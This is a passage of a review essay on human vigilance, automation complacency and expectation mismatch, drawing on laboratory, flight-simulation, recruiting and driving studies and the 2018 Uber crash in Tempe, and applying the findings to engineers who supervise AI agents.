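People miss more signals when signals are rare, even before they have had time to tire. Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six discs every two seconds and asked them to report any row in which one disc was slightly larger. These target rows made up between 2% and 36% of all rows. People reported targets more readily when targets were common, so both hits and false alarms rose with the share of targets. As the task went on, people became somewhat more reluctant to report a target, particularly when targets were rare, but their ability to tell targets from other rows did not change.

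People may try to report as many signals as they expect to occur. On this account, they expect too many at first and report fewer as the signals fail to appear. Klein and Feltmate cite an analysis of 30 published studies that strongly supports it. The account would also fit the finding that the students spotted fewer memorised words after three blocks without any.

When people search a large image, they also give up sooner if targets are rare. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) describes naval operators who search sonar scans of the seabed for threats and often find none in an entire dataset. An operator who stops early may never look at a threat she would have recognised. Someone reviewing an agent's files after weeks of clean results could likewise stop before reaching a problem.

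Smith and colleagues had 36 military personnel do a simulated version of this search while staying awake for more than 24 hours. When a program marked likely targets, their accuracy held steady as they grew more tired, but their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right. The experiment can't show that the markings kept them accurate, because the participants searched without markings only once, while still alert. The results suggest that a tired supervisor's confidence is a poor reason to keep her on watch.

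Detection of rare signals does not always decline over time. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study of people reading mammograms in which sensitivity did not fall during the session, and suggest that the high stakes helped. It may matter as much that a mammogram, unlike a double jump of Mackworth's clock hand, stays visible until the reader has finished.

### Why attention declines

According to one group of theories, watching is hard work that uses up mental resources faster than people can replace them. This fits the finding that the decrement is often larger in more demanding tasks and after loss of sleep. However, researchers have never agreed on what the resource is. It is probably not simply energy, because the brain's energy use stays nearly constant whether a person is resting or working on a task (Chong and Baldwin, 2021, *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*).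 Mackworth's telephone call is also hard to explain this way, because a conversation provides little rest.

Other researchers think performance declines because watching provides too little stimulation, so people become bored and their minds wander. People do report more unrelated thoughts as a task goes on, and making the task more varied or engaging can improve their performance. In some experiments they did better with two tasks than with one. But boredom alone doesn't explain why harder tasks can make the decline worse. Both accounts could be partly right if people do best at a moderate level of demand. Hemmerich and colleagues describe an experiment in which performance declined under low and high mental load but not under intermediate load, although researchers have not always replicated this result.

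The opportunity-cost model attributes the decline to a change in priorities. People weigh, mostly unconsciously, the benefit of continuing to monitor against other uses of their attention. As time passes and nothing happens, thinking about other things comes to seem more worthwhile. If the model is right, rewards should help. Chong and Baldwin cite an experiment in which people rewarded for good performance did better and stayed engaged longer, but in another experiment, cited by Hemmerich and colleagues, rewards helped only briefly. The model is hard to refute unless researchers can measure these costs and benefits separately from the performance they are meant to explain.

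Hancock argues that the vigilance decrement, the decline in detection during long monitoring, is largely a product of the laboratory, where someone else imposes the task and nothing depends on it. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that detection also declines in realistic automated driving and in military surveillance. Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single explanation will cover all cases. This makes it hard to choose a remedy, because a supervisor whose mental resources are exhausted needs less to do, while a bored one needs more.

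### People supervising automation

A supervisor of automation has even less to do than Mackworth's observers, who had to find the signals themselves, because the system handles most events correctly. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes a simulator study by Casner and Schooler in which pilots prepared to land. The pilots' minds wandered more when the automation did more and they had no need to interact with it. They tended to spend the free time thinking about unrelated matters instead of planning the rest of the flight.

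In *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018) had 16 people supervise an autopilot that steered a drone around obstacles. Participants acknowledged each manoeuvre and ordered an emergency descent if the autopilot's course would lead to a collision. About every two minutes, they answered a question on a second screen about what they had just been thinking. The share of answers that described thoughts unrelated to the task rose from 30% in the first ten minutes of a session to 47% in the last ten.

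Each participant did one session with an autopilot that erred in 7% of cases and one with an autopilot that erred in 40%. They trusted the less reliable autopilot less, but their minds wandered about as often in both sessions. Distrust may make a supervisor check more, but it apparently doesn't keep her mind on the task. Participants still caught roughly nine in ten errors in both sessions, helped by an orange circle that appeared when the drone came too close to an obstacle. A supervisor without such a signal might miss more errors when her mind wanders. The participants were also novices who supervised each autopilot for less than an hour.

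In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of waiting for a change from the effect of watching for a long time. They had 12 people supervise a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes. Four flight values fluctuated slightly all the time. Whenever one changed markedly, participants had to remember the direction of the previous marked change and judge whether the new one was in the same direction. The wait between marked changes varied from 8 to 92 seconds.

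Participants responded more slowly after longer waits for a change. Just before the change, they also moved their eyes less and rested them longer on one spot, which the researchers interpret as disengagement from the task. As the session went on, participants blinked more often and for longer, which suggests falling alertness, but their responses didn't slow. A supervisor can therefore be alert and still disengage from the task after a minute and a half in which nothing happens.

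Participants judged about 90% of the changes correctly, however long they had waited. This figure is a poor measure of missed changes, because Ficarella and colleagues left out the trials without a response, about a tenth of the total by their count. A program that used eye movements to predict whether the next response would be fast or slow was right at most 56% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. A company could not rely on such a program to detect when a supervisor has stopped paying attention.

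Professionals may also become less vigilant during long monitoring. In *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues (2020) recorded the brain activity of air traffic controllers during 45-minute simulations based on real traffic at Munich. An index of vigilance fell over the session, whether the automation did nearly everything or handed work back to controllers when their vigilance seemed low. But the researchers had trained this index to tell the first five minutes of a similar session from the last five, so it may partly measure the passing of time. They did not report whether the controllers missed more conflicts between aircraft.

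### Breaks, rotation and test signals

Even short breaks can help considerably. In one experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, people watched a version of Mackworth's clock and also pressed a button whenever a light flashed. Without interruptions, they detected fewer double jumps and reacted more slowly to the light as time went on. With a 30-second interruption every five minutes, their detection and reaction times worsened much less. In another experiment, people reacted faster again after an interruption 40 minutes into the watch, and a longer interruption helped more.

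The evidence for rotating supervisors is less direct. Mackworth found that observers recovered after a half-hour break, so two people who relieve each other every half-hour should each do better than one who watches throughout. But his observers had nothing to hand over, because they could judge each movement of the clock hand without knowing what had happened earlier. A rested engineer who takes over in the third hour of a database migration has not seen the agent's earlier steps, and unless she gets time to catch up, she may not recognise an error that depends on one of them. It is best to change supervisors while the agent is paused, with some overlap between the two.

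A company can also insert test signals, such as harmless imitations of dangerous requests, so that the supervisor has something to catch more often. The experiment with the discs suggests that she would then report more readily, catching more real errors but also stopping the agent needlessly more often. Test signals would therefore mainly help when her criterion for reporting is too strict. They also let the company give her feedback, because it knows the right answer, and feedback was one of the measures that worked in Mackworth's experiments.

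These benefits are inferred, since Baddeley and Colquhoun varied the number of real targets and did not add artificial ones. If the test requests are easy to recognise, the supervisor may learn to look for them and still miss the real ones. The company may also need many tests. If an agent makes 1,000 requests a day and one is dangerous, the company would have to add about 19 tests a day to raise the share of requests that should be refused to 2%, the lowest share in that experiment. Companies can also use planted faults to measure supervisors, but that requires a different design.

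### How far an agent's log resembles a dial

An engineer who watches an agent work faces several of the conditions that produce the vigilance decrement. Dangerous actions are rare, the log moves quickly, and most of it needs no response. She often has to compare what she sees with something she remembers, such as an instruction from the morning or a table the agent copied two hours ago. She also can't predict when the next important line will appear.

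A supervisor reading an agent's log has an easier task in some ways than someone watching for a clock hand to make a double jump in a vigilance experiment. The jump was over in a moment, but she can scroll back to a line in a log. Broadbent concluded in a 1971 review of vigilance research that detection does not decline when signals remain in view. The supervisor can usually read at her own pace too, which Hemmerich and colleagues list among the things that can help. Both advantages disappear if the agent keeps working while she reads, because the data may be gone by the time she reaches the line announcing its deletion.

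The engineer also has to understand the logs. Mackworth's observers knew what a signal looked like, but an agent's error may be an ordinary command applied to the wrong database. Only 39 of the 138 conditions that See and colleagues analysed used letters, digits or other symbols, and eight of those also required a comparison from memory. Even these tasks were far simpler than reading a log, so their results can't be used to predict how quickly the engineer would get worse at detecting errors.

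Research on reading is closer to the engineer's situation. A review by Gouraud and colleagues cites experiments in which people whose minds wandered understood less of a text and reacted less to its difficult passages. The engineer may likewise scroll through every line of the log and take in little of it. It would help to divide the log into sections that end where the agent can safely pause, and to have her write down after each one what the agent has changed and what it will do next. If she can't, she should reread the section before the agent continues.

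## Checking less as the system proves reliable

An engineer who has supervised ten migrations and found no mistakes has good reason to spend the afternoon on something else, so even if she is rested, she may not open the log for the eleventh. If she doesn't look, her skill at recognising errors makes no difference.

### Complacency and automation bias

Automation complacency means checking an automated system too seldom and therefore missing its failures or noticing them late. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) reports that most definitions share three elements: a person monitors an automated system, checks it less often than some standard requires, and performs worse as a result.

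Automation bias means following an automated system's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. A supervisor may make an error of omission, doing nothing because the system reported no problem, or an error of commission, doing the wrong thing because the system recommended it.

Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link complacency to missing advice and automation bias to wrong advice. Suppose the agent copies a table incompletely and raises no alarm. If the engineer never looks, she is complacent. If she reads the agent's statement in the log that all tables match and approves the deletion without comparing any, she shows automation bias. The two overlap, and Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, gives attention a central role in both.

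Complacency has a different cause from the vigilance decrement, which grows with time on watch and appears even when watching is the only task. A supervisor can be complacent in the first minute of her shift because the system was reliable last week, and a half-hour break won't change that.

### The multitask experiments

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments on whether people miss more failures when a machine normally handles the signals for them. In the experiments, 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer. In the multitask version, participants manually kept a target centred with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks, while a program monitored four gauges and corrected most of their malfunctions.

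*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the procedure with 24 participants. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten minutes. When the program caught one, a red light came on and the program corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to notice the drifting pointer and press the right key. After ten seconds the fault disappeared anyway, so someone who hadn't been looking was unlikely to learn of it.

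For half the participants, the program was equally reliable in every ten-minute block, catching either 14 of the 16 malfunctions or 9 of the 16. For the other half, it alternated between these two levels from block to block. The researchers told everyone to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but also said that the program was not completely reliable and that participants had to catch whatever it missed.

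In the first ten minutes, the two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the program's failures they caught. In all eleven later blocks, the group whose program varied in reliability caught more. Their detection rate rose above 80% after the fourth block, while the rate for the group with a constantly reliable program stayed low. For the last twenty minutes, the researchers shut the program off. The constant-reliability group then improved, but still caught fewer malfunctions than the other group.

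Both groups had detected malfunctions well when they did all three tasks by hand. In the experiment where watching the gauges was the only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. Detection therefore seems to suffer only when other tasks draw attention away from the automated one.

Eye-tracking studies support this reading. Merritt and colleagues cite research in which people who missed failures had looked less at the part of the screen showing the automated process. In two other studies, participants remained complacent even after researchers moved that display to the centre of the screen. A prominent dashboard may not help the engineer either if she is absorbed in a report on the same monitor.

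The level of reliability made little difference. Participants whose program missed seven malfunctions in every block did no better at catching them than those whose program missed two. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that when a system always behaves the same way, people form a view of it early and stop questioning that view. But they split 24 people into four subgroups, so they could easily have missed a real difference. Merritt and colleagues cite another study in which people detected more failures when reliability was lower, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

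Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not overcome it. They also concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. A company therefore can't rely on appointing a senior engineer, adding a second reviewer or telling both to be careful. People also become less watchful with use outside the laboratory. Nordhoff (2024), in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, cites research in which drivers of partly automated cars took up more side activities the longer they had used the system.

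### When a check is worth its cost

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that missing a failure doesn't prove complacency. A supervisor with several duties can't watch everything at once, so even if she divides her attention as well as possible, some failures will occur while she is looking elsewhere. To call her complacent, a researcher has to state how often she should have looked and show that she looked less often than that. Merritt and colleagues also argue that inferring complacency only from a missed error partly defines it by the result it is assumed to cause.

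How often she should look depends on what a check costs and what it can save. Let p be the chance that the agent's work contains a failure, d the chance that a check finds it, L the loss that finding it would prevent, and c the cost of the check. The check pays if

p × d × L > c

Suppose an agent does 1,000 routine jobs. Checking a job takes the engineer ten minutes, which costs her employer $15, and catches four out of five failures. Each failure that gets through costs $1,000. At first the agent fails in 2% of jobs, so a check saves $16 on average, slightly more than it costs. The table shows what happens as the agent improves and the engineer stops checking once a check costs more than it saves.

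| Chance of failure | Average saving per check | Does she check? | Failures in 1,000 jobs | Failures she catches | Failures that get through | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $16 | Yes | 20 | 16 | 4 | $19,000 |
| 0.5% | $4 | No | 5 | 0 | 5 | $5,000 |
| 0.2% | $1.60 | No | 2 | 0 | 2 | $2,000 |

When the chance of failure falls from 2% to 0.2%, she is right to stop checking. The company saves $17,000, and two failures get through instead of four. But the share of failures she catches drops from 80% to zero. Anyone who investigates one of the two failures will find that she didn't check the work, and an experimenter who planted a fault would record a miss.

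If she stops checking after a smaller improvement, more failures can get through than before. At a failure rate of 0.5%, the agent is four times as reliable as it was, but five failures reach the customer instead of four. In general, stopping the checks lets more failures through whenever the new failure rate is more than (1 − d) times the old one, where d is the share of failures the checks find. If checks find 80% of failures, the agent has to become five times as reliable to make up for the checks she no longer makes.

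The calculation also assumes that the same amount is at stake in every job. If deleting the old database could cost the company $1 million, checking first still saves an average of $1,600 at a failure rate of 0.2%, more than a hundred times what the check costs. The check remains worth making until failures become rarer than about one in 53,000. The engineer should stop checking the routine copying but keep checking the deletion. After hundreds of copies without errors, though, she may become less careful about the deletion too.

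The supervisor also doesn't know p, the agent's true failure rate. After 100 jobs without a failure, it could still be 3%, since an agent with that rate would complete 100 jobs without failing about one time in twenty. She can count unchecked jobs towards the 100 only if she would have found out about any failures without checking.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies this kind of reasoning to the flight simulation. It assigns penalties to the ways participants could divide their attention, and concludes that the best way was the same however reliable the program was. By that standard, people with constant, highly reliable automation incurred larger penalties than necessary. They also became more efficient over time, which is hard to reconcile with growing complacency. These findings depend on the penalties the model assigns, however,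 and the 1992 account of the instructions mentions no penalty for missing a malfunction.

One result of the experiment is evidence that its participants were not sampling correctly. Those whose system varied in reliability caught far more failures than those whose system was constant, yet they did not do measurably worse with the joystick or the fuel. The constant-reliability group could probably have checked more without doing worse at those tasks either. But with only 24 participants, a small decline might have gone unnoticed, so Moray and Inagaki's objection still has some merit. The experiments firmly establish that people check less, but it is less certain that they were wrong to do so.

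### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a formal model in which people have less reason to make an effort as an AI gets better. The AI then replaces their work instead of adding to it, so a person with a better AI can achieve less than a person with a worse one.

He tested this by hiring 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each for a software engineering job. *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a summary from Harvard Business School's AI Institute, describes how he randomly assigned them to work with an AI that was about 99%, 85% or 75% accurate, or without AI. The recruiters knew how accurate their AI was. According to an account quoted in Collins (2024), *Human-AI collaboration*, they had to judge the applicants' mathematical ability, using data from an international test of adult skills.

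Recruiters whose AI was 75% accurate outperformed those whose AI was 85% accurate. They spent more time on each application and were less likely to select the AI's recommended candidate automatically.

This result fits the arithmetic of the routine jobs. Raising the AI's accuracy from 75% to 85% cuts its errors from 25% to 15%, a 40% reduction. If careful recruiters corrected more than 40% of the weaker AI's errors, and recruiters with the stronger AI corrected none, the final choices would contain more errors with the stronger AI. Real recruiters fall between these extremes and add mistakes of their own, but the example shows that the result can occur without extreme laziness.

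These results don't show that companies should buy worse AI, and Dell'Acqua doesn't recommend it. Comparing the two groups of recruiters doesn't show whether the 85% AI would have done better with nobody correcting it. The recruiters also encountered errors often, about eleven in 44 résumés with the weakest AI and six or seven with the 85% one. An engineer whose agent fails once in 500 jobs gets far less practice at finding its mistakes, and telling her the exact failure rate might only confirm that checking is a poor use of her time.

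### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo driven by Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber relied on an attentive operator in the driver's seat to intervene if the system failed. Volvo's own emergency braking and driver-alertness functions did not work while Uber's system was driving.

The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her or predicted her path. Smart Cities Dive reports that it switched between the labels "vehicle", "pedestrian" and "other", and did not identify a collision as imminent until 1.2 seconds before impact. An operator who waited for the system to predict a collision would have had almost no time to act. An operator watching the road could probably have acted earlier, but how much earlier depends on when a person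 could have seen the pedestrian under the street lights.

Video from inside the car showed the operator glancing for an extended period towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, according to Bus & Motorcoach News. Fortune (2019) reports that she was watching a video. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the probable cause as her failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. She had been operating the car for about 19 minutes. Since the distraction lasted the whole trip, a gradual decline in attention is a poor explanation for this failure.

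In the flight simulation, people who only had to watch the gauges caught nearly everything. But the operator in Tempe brought a competing task with her, so giving supervisors no other work doesn't guarantee that they will only monitor the system.

Her inattention was still unjustified by Moray and Inagaki's standard. The chance of a fatal failure in any given minute was tiny, but the possible loss was a life, and watching the road meant little more than boredom for her. But someone else bore the loss. People who weigh only their own effort and risk will check too rarely when others bear the damage, and an engineer whose agent handles customers' records could do the same.

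The NTSB also faulted Uber, listing its ineffective oversight of its operators and its lack of adequate ways to deal with their automation complacency among the contributing causes. Fortune reports that, less than five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one, while its rival Cruise used two. It also reports that the Uber unit testing the cars had no formal safety plan. A second person in the car might well have objected to the phone, but Parasuraman and Manzey's finding about teams is a reason not to count on that, since two people can both come to trust the same system.

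### Getting supervisors to check again

Trainers can let supervisors experience system failures before they start work. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people use an automated aid to diagnose faults in a simulated process plant. Participants who had met rare failures of the aid during training checked more of its diagnoses than those who had trained only with a working aid. They still did not check everything they needed to, and the researchers doubted that such training could eliminate the risk. This is compatible with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training doesn't prevent automation bias, because training could still reduce it.

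Exposure to failures may not be enough to keep supervisors checking. In the flight simulation, participants whose program missed seven malfunctions every ten minutes overlooked many of them, and nothing alerted them afterwards to the ones they had overlooked. A trainer who plants a fault in an agent's work should therefore show the supervisor afterwards where it was, what a check would have revealed and what damage it could have done.

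Varying the system's reliability had the clearest effect. The advantage appeared within the second ten minutes, grew over two hours of simulated flight and persisted when the program failed completely at the end. But no company would want to deliberately make a good agent unreliable part of the time. The HBS AI Institute suggests gentler methods, such as marking borderline cases as uncertain or prompting people to think about a case before they see the recommendation. For example, the engineer could write down how many records she expects in a table before the agent shows its count. The recruiter experiment did not test these methods, so their effect on checking is a plausible guess.

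There is better evidence for returning the task to the person from time to time. In an experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), participants did the same kind of multitask simulation for three half-hour sessions. Everyone detected few automation failures in the first 40 minutes. Some participants then monitored the gauges themselves for ten minutes before the program took over again. Afterwards, they detected significantly more failures than participants whose gauges had stayed automated throughout. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* also cites returning control intermittently as a known way to prevent complacency.

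The 1992 report found no sign that handing a task back disrupts the supervisor's other work. In a separate experiment, 18 people had one of three tasks automated for ten minutes and then took it back, four times over. They did no worse after taking it back than they had before. However, only six people had each task automated, and the researchers left open whether longer periods of automation would worsen performance. The equivalent in a migration would be for the engineer to copy and compare one table herself in each run, which would also give her some of the hands-on practice that Bainbridge wanted for plant operators.

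Holding people accountable can also help. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that participants held accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less automation bias than others. Unlike people who are only told to be careful, these participants expected to have to justify what they did. Accountability also gives supervisors a reason to care about losses that would otherwise fall on someone else.

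It would be simpler to choose less complacent people in the first place, and questionnaires may help. According to Merritt and colleagues, several studies found that people's scores for a tendency towards complacency correlated with outcomes such as how well they detected errors. The team considered the usual questionnaire outdated, so they wrote a new one and asked 475 people online about their attitudes to monitoring automation. Their answers had a correlation of magnitude 0.42 with how often the same people said they would check a system in imaginary situations. The study did not observe anyone monitoring a real system, and what people do under a heavy workload may differ considerably from what they say they would do.

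None of the simulations lasted more than two hours, so they can't show whether a remedy would still work after months with an agent that rarely fails. Until someone tests this, a company should repeat both the manual work and the exposure to failures at intervals. Accountability also has to be maintained, because a supervisor can tick a box marked "reviewed" as easily as the drivers in research cited by Nordhoff manipulated the steering wheel so that the car would register them as attentive. If the engineer has to record which tables she compared and what she found, her manager can check her review by repeating one of the comparisons.

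## Acting after a warning that the system may fail

Suppose the engineer reads the agent's log carefully all afternoon. Her manager has warned her that the agent can make serious mistakes and that she must stop it if it does, but neither of them knows whether or when it will make one. She then reads in the log that the agent is about to delete the old database while one table is still half copied. She does nothing, because she assumes the agent will notice the missing records and wait.

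Drivers of partly automated cars can make the same mistake. Many cars have what engineers call level 2 automation, which means they can steer and keep their distance from the car ahead, but the driver has to watch the road and step in when the car meets something it can't handle. The driver has had a general warning, perhaps from the manual, but the car may give no signal at the critical moment.

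### Three experiments on a test track

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), 106 Volvo Cars employees supervised a car that drove itself around a test track. For about 30 minutes it followed another car almost flawlessly, at up to 70 km/h. Then the car ahead swerved around an obstacle in the lane, either a full garbage bag or a stationary car-shaped balloon. Drivers could first see the obstacle more than ten seconds before they reached it, but the car ahead then hid it until the swerve, about three seconds before impact.

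In the first experiment, 30 drivers learned that the car could manage the whole route alone, but that they should still supervise it. The car braked for the obstacle by itself, and only one driver had started steering before it braked. Over the half-hour, 11 of the 30 had looked away or closed their eyes for more than eight seconds at a stretch, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

In the other two experiments, the car did not brake. Sixteen drivers first read a two-page manual on the car's limits and their own responsibility. Another 60 had half an hour of training, mostly in a classroom and up to two weeks before the drive. Their trainers told them that the car did not detect objects on the road and that the drivers would have to brake or steer around them. All 76 got a reminder on the display if they looked away too much, and 30 of them also got one if they took their hands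 off the wheel.

Of these 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the obstacle.

| Instructions | Reminders | Obstacle | Drivers who crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-page manual | Eyes | Garbage bag | 5 of 16 |
| Training | Eyes | Balloon car | 3 of 15 |
| Training | Eyes | Garbage bag | 4 of 15 |
| Training | Eyes and hands | Balloon car | 5 of 15 |
| Training | Eyes and hands | Garbage bag | 4 of 15 |

The differences between the groups are small enough to be due to chance. The 60 trained drivers knew more than a general warning would have told them. They knew what kind of failure to expect, though not when, and 27% of them still crashed.

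The instructions and reminders changed where people looked. Ten to fifteen seconds before the obstacle, drivers had their eyes on the road 76% of the time in the first experiment and 93% in the later ones. In the second experiment, nobody looked away for more than eight seconds. The researchers changed the instructions and reminders together, so their effects are hard to separate. They also can't say how many crashes the two prevented, because the only group without reminders had a car that braked for the obstacle. The 28% therefore shows that these measures were not enough, but they may still have helped.

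### Seeing the obstacle without acting

Victor and colleagues call the cause an expectation mismatch. The driver sees the obstacle but expects the car to deal with it, so she does not conclude that she has to act. They compare this to two badminton players who both watch the shuttlecock fall between them because each expects the other to hit it. If they are right, a supervisor can be attentive and looking at the right place and still fail to intervene.

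The drivers' explanations support this account. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) cites an analysis of the interviews in which 95% of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to act. On a scale from one to seven, drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at 6.2 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who didn't crash.

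Some drivers explained that they expected this, despite having just learned the car's limits, because it had driven without error until then. But the half-hour was evidence only that the car could follow a road and another vehicle. The drivers had never seen it meet an obstacle, so they had learned nothing about how it would respond to one. Victor and colleagues suggest that trust built up through use can override what people were taught beforehand. An engineer whose agent has completed ten migrations could make the same error. If none of the ten included a half-copied table, she has little evidence of how the agent would handle one.

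Some drivers may simply have failed to notice the obstacle. Ten of the 21 who crashed said they had not noticed it before the car ahead swerved, although they had been looking at the road when it first came into view. People can look at an object and miss it when their attention is elsewhere, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. Victor and colleagues think the drivers were more likely paying attention but predicted wrongly, and they leave the question to further research.

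Drivers who looked at the road less were more likely to crash, although looking was not enough to prevent a crash. Among the trained drivers, 38% of those who crashed had glanced away in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who did not crash. Pipkorn and colleagues also cite a study of the same drivers in which 70% of those who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road during the preceding half-hour.

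### Where the delay arises

The two explanations predict different delays. Let T be the time between the obstacle coming into view and the impact. The driver needs time n to notice the obstacle, may spend time w waiting for the car to act, and needs time a to steer around it. She avoids the crash if

n + w + a < T

If drivers crash because they overlook the obstacle, those who crash should take a long time to notice it. If they crash because they expect the car to act, drivers who trust the car should notice the obstacle as early as anyone else but wait a long time before acting.

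Pipkorn and colleagues used video of the 76 drivers to time each one's first sign of surprise, first contact with the wheel and first steering movement. The 46 drivers who reported high trust showed surprise a median of 7.6 seconds before reaching the obstacle, and the 26 who reported low trust did so 7.3 seconds before, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the high-trust drivers started to steer only 1.1 seconds before the obstacle, compared with 1.9 seconds for the low-trust drivers. This delay of about 0.8 seconds, or 16 metres at 70 km/h, arose between noticing and acting. Of the drivers who crashed, a third never put a hand on the wheel and about half never began to steer.

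This fits an expectation mismatch well, but it doesn't explain why 25 of the 46 trusting drivers avoided the obstacle. Those 25 seem to have been surprised earlier than those who crashed, although the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Late noticing may therefore have contributed to some of the crashes.

Pipkorn and colleagues explain the longer wait with predictive processing, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts sensory input and responds when a prediction fails. An obstacle grows in the driver's view as the car approaches, and a driver who expects the car to brake will let the obstacle grow more before she becomes alarmed. The theory needs further assumptions to explain why some trusting drivers reacted in time. The researchers suggest that those drivers were still following the car ahead from moment to moment, while the ones who crashed were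 monitoring the drive only in general. The experiments did not test this directly.

The link between trust and crashing may also be weaker than it looks. All 21 drivers who crashed reported high trust, and none of the other 30 drivers crashed. But everyone rated their trust after the event. A driver who did nothing and hit a garbage bag may conclude that she must have trusted the car, and one who swerved may conclude that she didn't. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the result as an association. It doesn't show that making supervisors less trusting would prevent crashes.

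If the problem is that drivers wait for the car to act, telling them to take over should help, because it removes the doubt about who must act. In a separate experiment reported in *The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020), the car asked drivers to take over shortly before the hazard became visible, and none of them collided. The two experiments also differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

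### Hands on the wheel

Manufacturers often require drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, assuming that this will help them respond sooner. Of the 30 drivers who were reminded of this requirement, 28 had their hands on the wheel as they approached the obstacle, but the group started steering no earlier than the 30 trained drivers without the requirement. Nine drivers with the requirement crashed, compared with seven without it. With groups this small, the true effect could range from about 16 percentage points fewer crashes to 29 points more, so a useful benefit remains possible.

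Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues (2020), in *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*, did find a benefit from keeping a hand on the wheel. In a desktop driving simulator at Delft University of Technology, 26 students supervised an automated car while repeating numbers from a laptop screen. Half kept a hand on the wheel and half kept their hands off. After about a minute, the car drove towards a fallen tree without warning. Ten of the 13 students with their hands off did nothing, compared with two of the 13 with a hand on the wheel. A minute later they came to a stalled motorcycle, and two students in each group failed to respond.

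Both groups looked away about equally often, so the benefit of a hand on the wheel did not come from keeping drivers' eyes on the road. Cabrall and colleagues suggest that it reminded drivers that they were responsible for driving. This could also explain why the Volvo drivers did not benefit, since they had no laptop task and received reminders about where to look. The type of failure may also matter. Pipkorn and colleagues cite another study in which drivers who ignored warnings about their gaze had to put their hands on the wheel, and more of them then corrected a car drifting out of its lane.

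Outside the laboratory, requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel does not stop them from doing other things. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, describes drivers who used Pilot Assist, which had this requirement. They ate, groomed themselves and used electronic devices more often with the system on than when driving without it.

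Similarly, keeping the agent's stop button on her screen saves an engineer a second or two once she has decided to stop the agent, and it may remind her that stopping it is her job. But the button doesn't show her that the agent is going to delete a database it hasn't finished copying.

### Training that contradicts the system

Training can also give people the wrong expectations. Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021) tested this with 96 drivers at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*. They modified a car to make its steering assistance more or less capable. Some drivers received training that matched the version they drove, while others learned to expect a better or worse one. All of them drove first on public roads and then on a closed track, where they texted, watched a video or just drove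 until the car left its lane or a slow vehicle suddenly appeared ahead.

On public roads, drivers trained to expect a capable system took their hands off the wheel more often, including just before the surprise event, whether or not the system was capable. The training therefore influenced how they supervised the car more than the car's actual ability did. But neither training nor ability had a measurable effect on how fast they responded to the event. Russell and colleagues split 96 drivers across four combinations of training and ability and two kinds of event, so they could have missed a modest difference in response time.

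Several drivers in all four combinations relied on the cruise control to slow the car for the slow vehicle instead of braking themselves. This may have been reasonable, since such a system is designed to slow for a vehicle ahead. But a driver can easily come to expect the same response to a garbage bag or a stationary car. Similarly, the engineer may assume that because the agent has fixed mismatched records before, it will also notice a table it never finished copying.

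The surprise changed behaviour more than the training had. Afterwards, drivers in every group were more likely to have their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road, and they paid less attention to texts and videos. But their trust in the car did not fall measurably, and it rose over the whole session. Drivers can evidently become more watchful for a while without deciding that the car is less reliable.

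Detailed instructions did not keep most drivers' hands on the wheel in *Vehicle Automation Emergency Scenario*, an experiment by Loeb and colleagues. The researchers told drivers immediately before the drive that they were responsible for avoiding crashes, according to *Exploring Driver Disengagement During AV/ADAS Operation*, an article by FAAC, a company that sells simulators. When the simulated car then steered into oncoming traffic in a curve, 88% of the drivers had their hands off the wheel. In total, 53% of all the drivers crashed, including almost all of those aged 65 or over.

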